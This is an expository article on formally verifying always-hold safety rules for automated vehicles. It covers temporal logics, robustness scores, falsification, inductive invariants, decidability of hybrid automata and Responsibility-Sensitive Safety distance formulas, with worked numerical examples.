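# Formal verification of always-hold safety rules for autonomous vehicles

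## What an always-hold safety rule says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and researchers in control and robotics have spent years trying to apply it to automated vehicles, which do some or all of their own driving. The requirements people most want to prove for these vehicles are always-hold rules. Such a rule requires that some bad event, usually a collision, never happen in any drive that a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings allows.

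An automated vehicle repeats a loop of sensing, planning and acting many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) collect raw readings, and perception software, usually built on neural networks, turns them into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A planner uses that list to choose a path and speed for the next few seconds, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Automatic emergency braking uses a small version of this loop. The network detects an object 20 metres ahead in an image, the planner calculates that the gap is closing too fast, and the controller applies the brakes. Errors at one stage carry into the next, so even a flawless planner will drive into a lorry that the perception software failed to detect.

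### States, traces and properties

Proving anything about a drive requires a mathematical representation of it. A trace represents one drive as a sequence of states over time. Each state lists the values of everything the model tracks at one instant, such as the position, speed and heading of the car and of everyone near it.

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, described a system by the set of states it can be in, its initial state, and a relation that lists which states can follow which. Pnueli was writing about computer programs, but remarked that the framework also covers programs that manipulate physical objects, and gave robot driving as the example. The only restriction was that time must advance in discrete steps. A state can have several possible successors. If the car ahead might brake or hold its speed, the model includes both possibilities, so one initial state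 can lead to many traces.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of acceptable traces. These traces are infinite, so a run that ends is treated as repeating its last state forever. A system has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. If it can produce even one trace outside the set, the claim that it has the property is false, and that trace is a counterexample.

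### Bad things that never happen, good things that eventually do

The distinction between safety and liveness goes back to Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. Lamport was studying programs in which several processes run at once, where the number of possible execution orders is so large that nobody can test them all. Proving such a program correct, he argued, means proving two different types of statement. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His running example has one process putting messages into a buffer while another takes them out, and the safety property is that the first never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. (In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he says he "stole" both words from Petri nets, an older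 notation for concurrent systems.)

For a car, "never touch another road user" is a safety property and "eventually reach the destination" is a liveness property. A car that stays in the garage satisfies the safety property but never reaches its destination, so a proof of safety alone does not show that a vehicle is useful.

The two types also differ in what a recording can show. If a car's log contains a collision at minute 12, the rule against collisions stays broken however the drive continues. Alpern and Schneider defined safety properties this way. A property P is a safety property if, for every trace outside P, there is some moment i such that every possible continuation of the first i states is also outside P. The bad thing can be anything, provided there is an identifiable point at which it has happened.

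Suppose a log shows six hours of driving and no arrival. The car could still arrive in hour seven, so the log doesn't prove that the car broke a requirement to arrive eventually. This requirement is a liveness property, which means that every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. A finite recording can show that a car broke an always-hold rule, but never that it violated a liveness property.

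A requirement that something happen by a deadline is a safety property under the definition above. For example, a car that must "reach the destination within ten minutes" has broken the rule if it has not arrived by then, and nothing it does later can change that. The rule sounds like a liveness property, and *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, a survey of the field by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), lists it as an example of eventuality. Most requirements that an engineer would write for a car have a deadline, so the always-hold form covers more of them than it first seems to.

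In logic, the term "safety property" also covers rules that have little to do with danger. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification in this sense, although changing lanes is acceptable driving and may well be necessary for a left turn. The requirement that an ambulance eventually reach the hospital is a liveness property, not a safety property, even though someone's life depends on it. In what follows, "safety property" has the technical meaning.

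Many safety properties concern single states. For example, a snapshot is enough to tell whether two vehicles overlap. A rule that every snapshot must pass is called an invariant property. The rule "Never enter the junction without first having stopped at the line" depends on the car's history, because a snapshot of the car in the junction does not show whether it stopped. Engineers often turn such a rule into an invariant by adding a memory variable to the state that records whether the car has stopped. This is useful because people can prove invariants by finding an inductive invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves.

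### Writing "always" in logic

English is a poor medium for proofs, and Pnueli's contribution was a notation. Linear temporal logic, the modern descendant of his system, takes ordinary statements that are true or false in a state, joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds operators for time. The two most important are:

- G p ("globally", or "always"): p is true now and at every later moment.
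- F p ("finally", or "eventually"): p is true now or at some later moment.

Pnueli defined G p ("always p") to mean that p holds at all times, and F p ("eventually p") to mean that p holds at some time. Each operator can be defined from the other using negation, since "always p" means the same as "it is not the case that eventually not p". "Never collide" becomes G(gap > 0), where the gap is the distance to the nearest other road user. The operator U, for "until", joins two statements, and p U q means that q eventually becomes true and p holds until then.

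Mehdipour and colleagues give the traffic rule G(por → (sd U pos)), where por means "a pedestrian is on the road", sd means "the car slows down" and pos means "the pedestrian is on the sidewalk". In words, whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car must slow down until she reaches the sidewalk. This rule combines an always-hold (safety) requirement with a liveness requirement. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is one of their examples of a mixture. Here the safety part is "the car never stops slowing down while she is still on the road", and the liveness part is "she eventually reaches the sidewalk", which is a demand on the pedestrian. If she stands in the road for ever, the formula is false even though the car has done nothing wrong. Anyone formalising traffic law has to notice this and choose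 a weaker "until" that does not require her to reach the sidewalk.

Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not how much time passes between them. Pnueli set aside the question of whether a system responds within microseconds or within ten seconds, but that difference is central to braking. Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators, so "slow down and come to a complete stop within 5 seconds" becomes sd U[0,5] stop.

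For numerical rules, vehicle researchers most often use signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* for quantities that vary continuously in time. Its basic statements are inequalities between numbers. An early use was checking simulated circuits. In an example from a later paper by Maler and Nickovic, the absolute value of a signal x must always be less than 6, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The same notation can describe driving, with speed as the signal instead of voltage. The rule that a vehicle must always stay below a speed limit is written G[0,T](v(t) < vmax), where T is the length of the scenario.

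### A score instead of a yes or no

Because the basic statements are inequalities, a trace can satisfy them by a larger or smaller margin. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) gave the standard motivation for measuring this margin in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, which uses metric temporal logic. They drew two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One obeys it comfortably, but the other only just reaches the threshold, and a little random noise makes it fail. A true-or-false verdict does not distinguish between these signals, so Fainekos and Pappas defined a number, the robustness, that measures how much disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes.

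Scores in signal temporal logic are simple to calculate. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates self-driving software against rules in this logic, writes each basic statement as f(x(t)) ≥ 0, and the usual score of such a statement is the value of f. "A and B" is only as well satisfied as the worse of the two, so its score is the minimum of their scores. "A or B" gets the maximum. "Always" is a chain of "and"s, one for each instant, as *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) spells out, so its score is the minimum over time.

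Take a car that must keep a minimum distance behind the vehicle ahead. Define the spare distance as the actual gap minus the required one, and suppose that at five successive instants it is:

| Instant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare distance (metres) | 6 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |

The score for "the spare distance is always at least zero" is the lowest entry, −0.5, so the car broke the rule by half a metre at instant 4. Larger spare distances before or after that instant don't change the result, even though the average is 2.3 metres. If the rule were "the spare distance is eventually at least zero", the score would be the highest entry, 6.

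A trace satisfies the rule if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states this as a theorem before developing an alternative score. A trace with a score of exactly zero could either satisfy or violate the rule. The size of the score also matters. If the lowest spare distance on a drive were 1 metre, an error of less than a metre in measuring it would not change whether the drive was judged to satisfy the rule.

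A rule that combines "keep your distance" with "keep to the limit" takes the minimum of a value in metres and a value in kilometres per hour, so somebody has to choose how to scale them. A recording also contains only samples, so it can miss a violation between readings. Suppose the fourth reading had been +0.5, with one reading a second and a spare distance that can change by up to 4 metres per second. Every sample would then be positive, but between the readings of 1 and 0.5 the spare distance could have fallen as low as −1.25 metres and recovered. Under those limits, only a sampled score above 2 metres would rule out a hidden violation. Fainekos and Pappas worked out general conditions of this sort, under which reasoning about samples is valid for the continuous signal.

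The minimum is one possible robustness measure. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several, some of which score timing instead of distance. One of those may suit a planner better. For judging whether an always-hold rule held, the minimum has the advantage of depending only on the worst moment.

### "Never crash", written in full

A score belongs to one trace. The rule that people care about covers all of them, and the "always" operator supplies only one of the "for all"s involved. Written out, "this car never crashes" is closer to:

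for all x₀ in X₀, for all w in W, for all v in V, for all t ≥ 0: d(t) > 0

Here d(t) is the distance to the nearest other road user at time t. It depends on x₀, the starting state; w, everything the other road users do; and v, the stream of sensor readings. The same driving program must satisfy the rule for every combination of x₀, w and v.

The time layer limits what a proof covers, although it looks like the most harmless layer. The speed-limit formula above stops at T. If T is ten seconds, a proof of the formula doesn't cover the eleventh second unless the car ends the first ten in a state where the same argument applies again.

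The set of starting states, X₀, must exclude states from which a crash is unavoidable, or the rule will be false. Roboticists call these inevitable collision states. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h five metres behind a stationary lorry will hit the lorry whatever trajectory the car takes. Whoever verifies the rule must also prove that the car never enters such a state later.

W causes more trouble. If it contains everything physically possible, the rule is false, since another driver can ram a car stopped at a red light. One way to get a provable statement is to shrink W with environment assumptions, such as a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. Another is to change the claim itself, as Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, did with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules under which the car never causes a crash.

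The set V is enormous. A single colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, and a camera delivers a stream of such images. V has to include images with glare, dirt on the lens, and perhaps a sticker that someone put on a sign to fool the network. No one knows how to write down which of these images contain a pedestrian. This is one reason to state the rule as a distance in metres between physical bodies rather than in terms of image labels.

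Each "for all" in the claim adds a minimum to its score, so the score of the whole claim is the smallest spare distance at any moment of any drive that X₀, W and V permit. A test drive samples only one of these drives. A negative score on it disproves the claim, but a positive score shows only that the rule held on that drive.

### What goes into a proof

A verification tool takes three inputs. The system model describes how the car moves and what its controller does in each state. The environment model describes everything else, including the road, the other people on it and what they might do. The specification is the rule, for instance G(gap > 0). The tool then determines whether the system satisfies the specification in that environment. If it does not, the tool usually produces a counterexample, a concrete trace that engineers can replay.

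The specification says only that the rule must hold at all times. The starting states, behaviour of others and sensor readings for which it must hold are defined in the two models, where a reader of the headline result is unlikely to look. Two groups can therefore both announce a proof of "never crash", with the same formula, and have shown very different things. An environment model that allows too much behaviour produces counterexamples that no driver could have avoided, while one that allows too little yields a proof that covers only roads where nobody brakes hard or swerves. Much of the disagreement over verified driving is about whether anyone can write an environment model that is both true of real traffic and restrictive enough to prove something.

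Researchers and companies take four positions on verifying always-hold safety rules. Some prove before the car drives that it will always obey the rule, and accept the assumptions the proof requires. Others check the rule while the car is driving, using the actual traffic around it. A third group considers measured failure rates better evidence than any proof, and a fourth doubts that a theorem about a model ever applies to a real car on the road. They disagree most about what a proof may assume about other road users, how it can account for perception that a network has learned from data, and whether it still holds when someone tries to make the sensors fail.

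## Why "for all" makes verification hard

Logicians call each "for all" in the rule "this car never crashes" a universal quantifier. Universal claims like this are hard to prove. Even after a million crash-free drives, the car could crash on the next one, and a single crash would make the rule false.

An existential claim, which says that something exists, works the other way round. One crash proves "there is a drive on which this car crashes", but refuting that claim requires ruling out a crash on every drive. The claim is the negation of "this car does not crash on any drive", so settling one also settles the other.

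A claim about probability, such as "the chance of a crash is below one in a million per hour," can be true even if the car crashes, since a car with a rate that low will still crash occasionally. No finite record strictly proves or refutes such a claim, but a record can make it more or less plausible.

A low rate is still very different from "never". Suppose a car has a steady one-in-a-million chance of failing in each hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance that it gets through a million hours without a failure is

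(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

A car that fails on average once per million hours has about a 37% chance of a clean record over a million hours of driving, and about a 0.005% chance over ten million. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) repeats an estimate that supporting a rate of one death per billion hours takes around a billion hours of driving.

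A universal claim is also refuted by a single violation, even one that would occur only once in a thousand years. The verifier therefore doesn't have to estimate how often pedestrians run into the road, but her proof has to cover every sequence of events the model allows, however rare.

### Searching for a counterexample

Since one bad trace is enough to show that an always-hold rule fails, a lot of safety testing consists of looking for one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) calls this task falsification and defines it as finding a sequence of disturbances that makes the system break its specification. A disturbance is anything in the environment that the tester can vary, such as how hard the car ahead brakes. The tester treats the driving software as a black box, feeding it inputs and observing what it does without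 analysing its code.

Random search works badly when failures are rare, so most methods use an objective function that measures how close each simulated drive came to failing. The robustness score of a temporal logic formula is a natural choice. Suppose a simulated car follows a lorry, and one braking pattern by the lorry leaves a minimum spare distance of 6 metres while another leaves 2. The search keeps the second pattern, varies it slightly and reruns the simulation, repeating this process until the score drops below zero or the tester runs out of time.

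The score can mislead the search. Corso and colleagues warn that it can change abruptly, and that a variable with large numerical values can outweigh the others. The search may also find crashes in which other drivers behave as no real driver would. Some methods therefore penalise unlikely disturbances, or ones in which the surrounding cars break traffic law. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that falsification also tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leaves the rest unexplored.

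Finding a failure is a weak test of a car in a city, because "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash", as Anthony Corso remarked in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022). His answer was to look for the most likely failure and then estimate the probability of failure. Both tasks require a model of how likely each disturbance is, whereas a "for all" claim treats disturbances the same however often they occur.

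If the search finds nothing, further sampling increases confidence, but a proof could require a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples, according to Corso and colleagues. Even if the lorry is the only other vehicle and chooses only between braking, coasting and accelerating, ten choices a second give it 3^100 possible behaviours in ten seconds, or about 5 × 10^47.

### How induction covers unlimited time

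Mathematicians have a standard way to prove something about infinitely many steps without checking them one by one. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, apply it to cars. KeYmaera is a program that helps people construct proofs about hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with the separate decisions of a controller. To prove that a rule always holds, the user supplies a condition J and shows that:

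- J is true at the start.
- If J is true before a step, it is true after every step that the model allows.
- Whenever J is true, the rule is satisfied.

J is then true after one step, therefore after two, and so on for ever. The first two tests make J an inductive invariant.

The rule itself often fails as a choice for J. A car 10 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, satisfies the rule "distance above zero". But it needs v²/2b = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking deceleration. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall after about half a second, still travelling at 17 m/s. "Distance above zero" can therefore be true before a step and false after it, so it fails the second test because it includes the car's position but not its speed.

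A stronger condition includes the speed. Let x be the distance to the wall and require

v² ≤ 2bx

which is to say that the stopping distance is no longer than the distance left. While the car brakes, x shrinks at rate v, so the right-hand side shrinks at rate 2bv. The speed falls at rate b, so the left-hand side also shrinks at rate 2bv. The difference between the two sides never changes, and an inequality that was true when braking began stays true until the car stops. Because v² can't be negative, the inequality also guarantees that x is at least zero, and that x reaches zero only if the car has come to rest. (To keep the distance strictly above zero, replace ≤ with <. The argument is the same.)

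The car in the example fails the first test, since 400 is more than 2 × 5 × 10 = 100. If it had started 45 metres away, it would have passed and stopped 5 metres short. A few lines of algebra cover every combination of speed and distance that satisfies the inequality, and all later times.

So far the car only brakes. A controller that is also allowed to accelerate has to leave room for its own delays. In one of the tutorial's examples, a car approaches a stop sign with a controller that gets new readings at least every ε seconds and can accelerate at a rate A. Before accelerating, it must check that it could do so for the full ε seconds and still stop in time:

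v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ x

For a car at 20 m/s with the same brakes, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a tenth of a second between readings, the left-hand side comes to 42.8 metres instead of 40. Quesel and colleagues point out that no fixed safety margin used in place of this formula is large enough for every controller.

Finding the right condition is usually the hard part, and a failed proof can help. Quesel and colleagues deliberately wrote a controller that could accelerate anywhere before the stop sign. KeYmaera generated a counterexample in which the car starts 23 units before the sign at a speed of 986 and, a tenth of a time unit later, is 75.79 units past it. No car goes that fast, but the model did not rule it out. The unfinished proof also contained a formula that, when rearranged, is almost the braking condition they needed.

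A universal claim is automatically true if the model excludes every trace that could break it, so a proof can succeed even when the controller is unsafe. Quesel and colleagues illustrate this with a cruise control that must never exceed a set speed. They wrote the speed limit into the equations of motion, so no trace could go above it. The proof succeeded, and it still succeeded when they replaced the controller with one that always accelerates.

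Researchers still use this kind of proof for driving software. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) proves a safety controller correct with essentially the wall condition, namely that the remaining distance is at least the minimum stopping distance. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses a longer invariant with several parts and proves that the vehicle's motion preserves each one. The 2026 paper redoes an older proof from scratch because recent versions of the prover, KeYmaera X, no longer include some of the proof commands that the older proof used.

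### Over-approximation and false alarms

A tool can calculate where the car might go instead of guessing an invariant. The reachable set contains all the states the car could be in at a given time, and the rule holds if none of them is a crash. Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so tools compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones.

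If the larger set contains no crash, neither does the smaller set inside it, so the method misses no crash that is possible in the model. But a crash in the larger set may lie in the part that the car can't reach.

Suppose the model allows two situations, one with a car 45 metres from a wall at 20 m/s and the other with the car 15 metres away at 10 m/s. The stopping distances are 40 and 10 metres, so both are safe. A tool that stores one range for speed and another for distance will record 10 to 20 m/s and 15 to 45 metres. Those ranges include a car doing 20 m/s only 15 metres from the wall, which would crash, so the tool raises an alarm about a situation that never arises. Someone has to inspect the counterexample to discover this, as Quesel and colleagues note, or the tool can split the ranges into smaller pieces and try again, which takes more computation.

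The guarantee applies only to the model. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at 3 m/s² instead of 5, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 67 metres to stop and can leave the computed set.

Engineers sometimes over-approximate on purpose to simplify a proof. A realistic braking formula includes the car's mass, braking torque, friction and air resistance. Each extra variable can make the proof much slower, because the method KeYmaera uses for its final arithmetic takes, in the worst case, doubly exponential time in the number of variables. Quesel and colleagues instead let the deceleration take any value between a minimum b and a maximum B. Their proof also covers the realistic formula, provided the deceleration it gives stays within those limits, but the car always has to plan for the weakest braking, b.

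*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes a related tool, the barrier certificate. This is a function of the state that is at or below some level in every starting state, exceeds that level in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. For the braking car, v² − 2bx is such a function, with zero as the level. Finding a barrier certificate proves that the system is safe, but Samari and colleagues stress that failing to find one allows no conclusion, because the system may be safe even if no function of the chosen kind is a barrier certificate.

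### What an algorithm can decide

Computer scientists have used hybrid automata to study whether a program could settle all these questions without human help. A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model with a finite number of modes, such as "accelerating" and "braking". In each mode, numerical variables change continuously according to stated laws, and the automaton can jump to another mode when certain conditions hold. The reachability question asks whether the automaton can get into a given set of states. If those states are crashes, an answer of "no" proves the safety rule. The question is decidable for a class of models if some algorithm finishes with the right answer for every model in the class.

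Reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same rate. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) looked for the point at which it becomes undecidable. They studied rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change stays within a fixed interval in each mode. In their example, the water level in a tank falls at 2 to 4 cm per second or rises at 1 to 3 cm per second, depending on a valve.

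"What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?" proved that reachability is decidable for rectangular automata under two restrictions. The automaton may never compare two variables that have different rate intervals, and it must reset a variable to a new value whenever that variable's rate interval changes. Dropping either restriction makes reachability undecidable, as does adding even one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to a timed automaton. The proof shows that these automata can imitate two-counter machines, very simple computers for which no algorithm can always predict whether they will halt. An algorithm that decided reachability would also decide halting, so no such algorithm can exist.

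Cars fall outside the decidable class. When a driver brakes after accelerating, the rate of change of the car's speed switches from positive to negative, but the speed itself doesn't reset. The car's position also changes at a rate that depends on its speed, which a rectangular automaton can't express exactly.

Setting a time limit helps only in some cases. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that, for runs of limited duration, reachability becomes decidable for rectangular automata without the reset restriction, provided no variable ever decreases. If variables can both rise and fall, as a car's speed does, the problem remains undecidable. Even the decidable case is extremely hard to compute. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) places it among the hardest problems that a machine that always guesses correctly can solve in exponential time.

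| Class of model | Is reachability decidable? |
|---|---|
| Timed automata | Yes |
| Rectangular automata with both restrictions | Yes |
| Timed automata plus one stopwatch | No |
| Rectangular automata, limited time, no decreasing variables | Yes |
| Rectangular automata without resets, limited time, variables that rise and fall | No |

Undecidability means that no single program can give the right answer for every model in the class. It doesn't make any particular car impossible to verify, and the wall proof, for example, took a few lines.

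For some undecidable classes, the asymmetry between refuting and proving safety returns. *Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems* pairs reachability with avoidance, the question of whether the system always stays out of the given states. If one procedure eventually confirmed every "yes" for reachability and another did so for avoidance, running both in parallel would decide both questions. So where reachability is undecidable but a search would eventually find any crash that exists, no procedure can confirm safety for every safe model. For hybrid systems in general, Quesel and colleagues report that the verification problem is "not even semi-decidable".

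In practice, people restrict the models, accept that a tool may never finish, or guide the proof by hand. *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models*, by Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues, replaces the vehicle's curved motion with a simpler path, surrounded by a band wide enough to contain all steering errors. It then divides time into steps, which makes the problem decidable, and uses a tool to check whether the vehicle avoids obstacles in every state of every path. The tool found bugs in one published collision-avoidance algorithm and proved that an improved version was free of them in the model.

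Even stating the problem has been hard. In 2018, Roohi and colleagues wrote down five problems based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for cars on a straight road. They examined nine automatic verification tools and could not specify the problems in any of them.

### Who has to choose first

The claims so far have concerned one fixed controller, c, facing every possible behaviour w of the other road users:

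for all w: c stays safe against w

An engineer who has no controller yet faces a different problem, which Samari and colleagues call synthesis:

there is a c such that, for all w: c stays safe against w

Putting "there is" before "for all" makes the search much larger, because each candidate c needs its own "for all" check. The order also matters. Suppose a cyclist ahead is about to swerve left or right, and a car must pass on the other side. For every swerve there is a safe side, so the car can pass safely if it can wait to see which way the cyclist goes. If it has to commit first, it needs one side that is safe for both swerves, and there is no such side.

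Real driving alternates between the two. Another driver moves, the car responds, the driver moves again, and the car has to choose each response without knowing what comes next. This is a game, which the car wins if it can keep responding forever without crashing. A rule for choosing responses is a controller, so when the car sees each move before it responds, winning the game and finding a safe controller are the same task. Reaction time and poor visibility can make the car commit before it sees the other driver's move, which makes the claim harder to satisfy.

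The logic behind KeYmaera can express these differences. Quesel and colleagues give the formula ∃p [α]⟨β⟩φ, where ∃p means "there is a value of p", [α] means "after every run of α" and ⟨β⟩ means "after at least one run of β". If p is a following distance, α the movement of the car in front and β the response, the formula means that for some following distance, a good response exists whatever the car in front does. The formula can be true even if the controller doesn't choose that response. To guarantee a good response, the engineer has to settle the controller's design and prove the formula with [β] in place of ⟨β⟩, so that every run of β ends well.

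The table sets out what each type of claim demands.

| Claim | What refutes it | What establishes it | Does the answer depend on how often situations occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This controller never crashes | One counterexample | A proof that covers every trace, for example by an inductive invariant or an over-approximation | No |
| This controller crashes on some drive | A proof that it never crashes | One trace with a crash | No |
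| The chance of a crash per hour is below a stated rate | Too many crashes for the rate to be plausible, or a calculation that gives a higher rate | Enough representative driving, to a chosen level of confidence, or a calculation from known probabilities | Yes |
| Some controller is safe against every behaviour | A proof that every controller fails against some behaviour | One controller, with a proof that it never crashes | No |
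| The car can always answer the other driver's next move safely | A strategy for the other driver that forces a crash whatever the car does | A rule for choosing answers, with a proof that it works against every sequence of moves | No |

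## Never causing a crash instead of never crashing

On a busy motorway, other drivers can force a crash whatever an automated car does. A car in the middle lane, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, has nowhere to go if they close in together. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) used this situation to rule out the claim that an automated vehicle will never be involved in an accident. A rule against getting boxed in would confine the car to the car park, because driving on any motorway with more than two lanes leads to this situation.

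No proof technique can show that an autonomous vehicle will never crash, because that claim is false. Three Mobileye researchers proposed a weaker rule that could be proved: the car never causes a crash and compensates for other people's reasonable mistakes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is their formal version of this rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took the idea from tort law, where the duty of care requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for the worst that everyone nearby could physically do would be unable to drive at all. Human drivers assume that others will stay within reasonable limits, and RSS puts numbers on those limits. The rules were meant to agree with human judgement about who was careless, but also to let a car drive assertively enough to fit into traffic. If care meant never making another driver adjust,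 for instance, a car waiting for a large enough gap to change lanes would block the road. The rules also had to be practical to verify, which they would not be if an action that looked harmless now could lead, much later, to a crash that was the car's fault.

RSS starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit someone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
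4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The third rule means that a green light doesn't entitle a car to drive into someone who is stuck in the junction.

None of the five rules is precise enough to prove. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), which introduces RSS from the viewpoint of logic, describes the precise version of a rule as a condition paired with a manoeuvre. The car can check the condition from present positions and speeds, and if it begins the manoeuvre while the condition is true, it will not collide. In the original RSS paper, the condition is a safe distance and the manoeuvre is called the proper response.

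### The safe distance

Take two cars in one lane, both moving forwards. The distance between them is safe if the rear car avoids a collision in the following worst case. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car speeds up as much as the model allows until its response time has passed, and then brakes at only the minimum rate the model requires. The smallest safe distance is

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

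Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car's greatest acceleration during that time is a, and its least braking afterwards is b_min. The hardest the front car may brake is b_max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and acceleration is at most 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 5 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less.

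| Term | What it measures | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its present speed before it responds | 10 |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra distance from speeding up during that time | 0.25 |
| (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) | Rear car's braking distance from its new speed of 21 m/s | 44.1 |
| v_f²/(2·b_max) | Front car's braking distance (subtract) | 25 |

The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres, or about one and a half seconds of travel. The zero in the formula applies when the front car is much faster. For a car doing 10 m/s behind one doing 30, the rest of the formula comes to about −39 metres, so the safe distance is zero and any gap is safe.

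The last term is subtracted because the front car keeps moving while it brakes, which gives the rear car more room. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres and the safe distance rises to 34.35 metres. If it can stop instantly, there is nothing to subtract, and the safe distance is 54.35 metres.

Now suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 29.35 metres, assuming the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². The front car stops with its back bumper 29.35 + 20 = 49.35 metres ahead of where the rear car's front bumper was when the braking began. In the worst case the rear car needs 54.35 metres to stop, so it is 5 metres short and hits the front car at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). The algebra is still correct, but the proof doesn't apply because the front car braked harder than the assumed limit.

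The rear car could still have avoided this crash by braking at 5.7 m/s² instead of 5 once it had responded. Hasuo describes b_min as the hardest comfortable braking, so a real car may well be able to brake harder, and the fifth rule then requires it to do so. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a car can brake harder than b_min.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. The rear car cannot know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake. A high b_max makes the assumption true more often but leads to extremely defensive driving, and an infinite b_max means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. They argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

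The formula uses the gap only at the start and after both cars have stopped, so the proof has to show that the gap can't close in between. The argument relies on b_min being smaller than b_max, which means that once the rear car has responded, the front car loses speed faster. If their speeds are ever equal after that, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both stop. If the front car starts out much faster, the gap may grow the whole time. Either way, the gap is smallest at the start or at the end.

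Without that condition, the formula can accept a gap that leads to a crash. For example, if response time is ignored, a rear car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, and so does a front car that travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². The formula therefore accepts any gap between them, but the rear car gains more than 8 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so the cars would collide if they started 8 metres apart.

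### Dangerous situations and proper responses

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthways and sideways, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. This distance must leave a small margin between the cars even in the worst case, where both accelerate sideways towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways. Real cars wander slightly in their lanes, so RSS disregards sideways movements smaller than this margin.

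A situation is dangerous for two cars when both distances are unsafe. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthways but may be safe sideways, while for a car following another in the same lane it is the other way round. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last:

- If a car has closed in on the one ahead, the rear car may do anything during its response time except accelerate by more than a. It must then brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the situation is dangerous. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than b_max.
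- If a car has drifted towards one alongside it, both must stop moving towards each other. A car that is holding its lane has nothing to change, so if the two collide, the one that drifted is responsible.

When two cars meet head on in one lane, both have to brake, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. The car on the wrong side must brake harder. The safe distance is 138.1 metres with the numbers above for the car on the wrong side and braking of 3 m/s² for the other.

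Junctions needed further definitions because a car approaching on a side road moves sideways very fast relative to the main road. Under the basic definitions, every car on the main road would have to slow down for it. RSS therefore assigns priorities to routes. The situation is safe if the car without priority can still stop before entering the main road, or if it is already in front and the car with priority can brake in time. In the second case the car with priority must brake, which is how RSS formalises the principle that right of way is "given, not taken".

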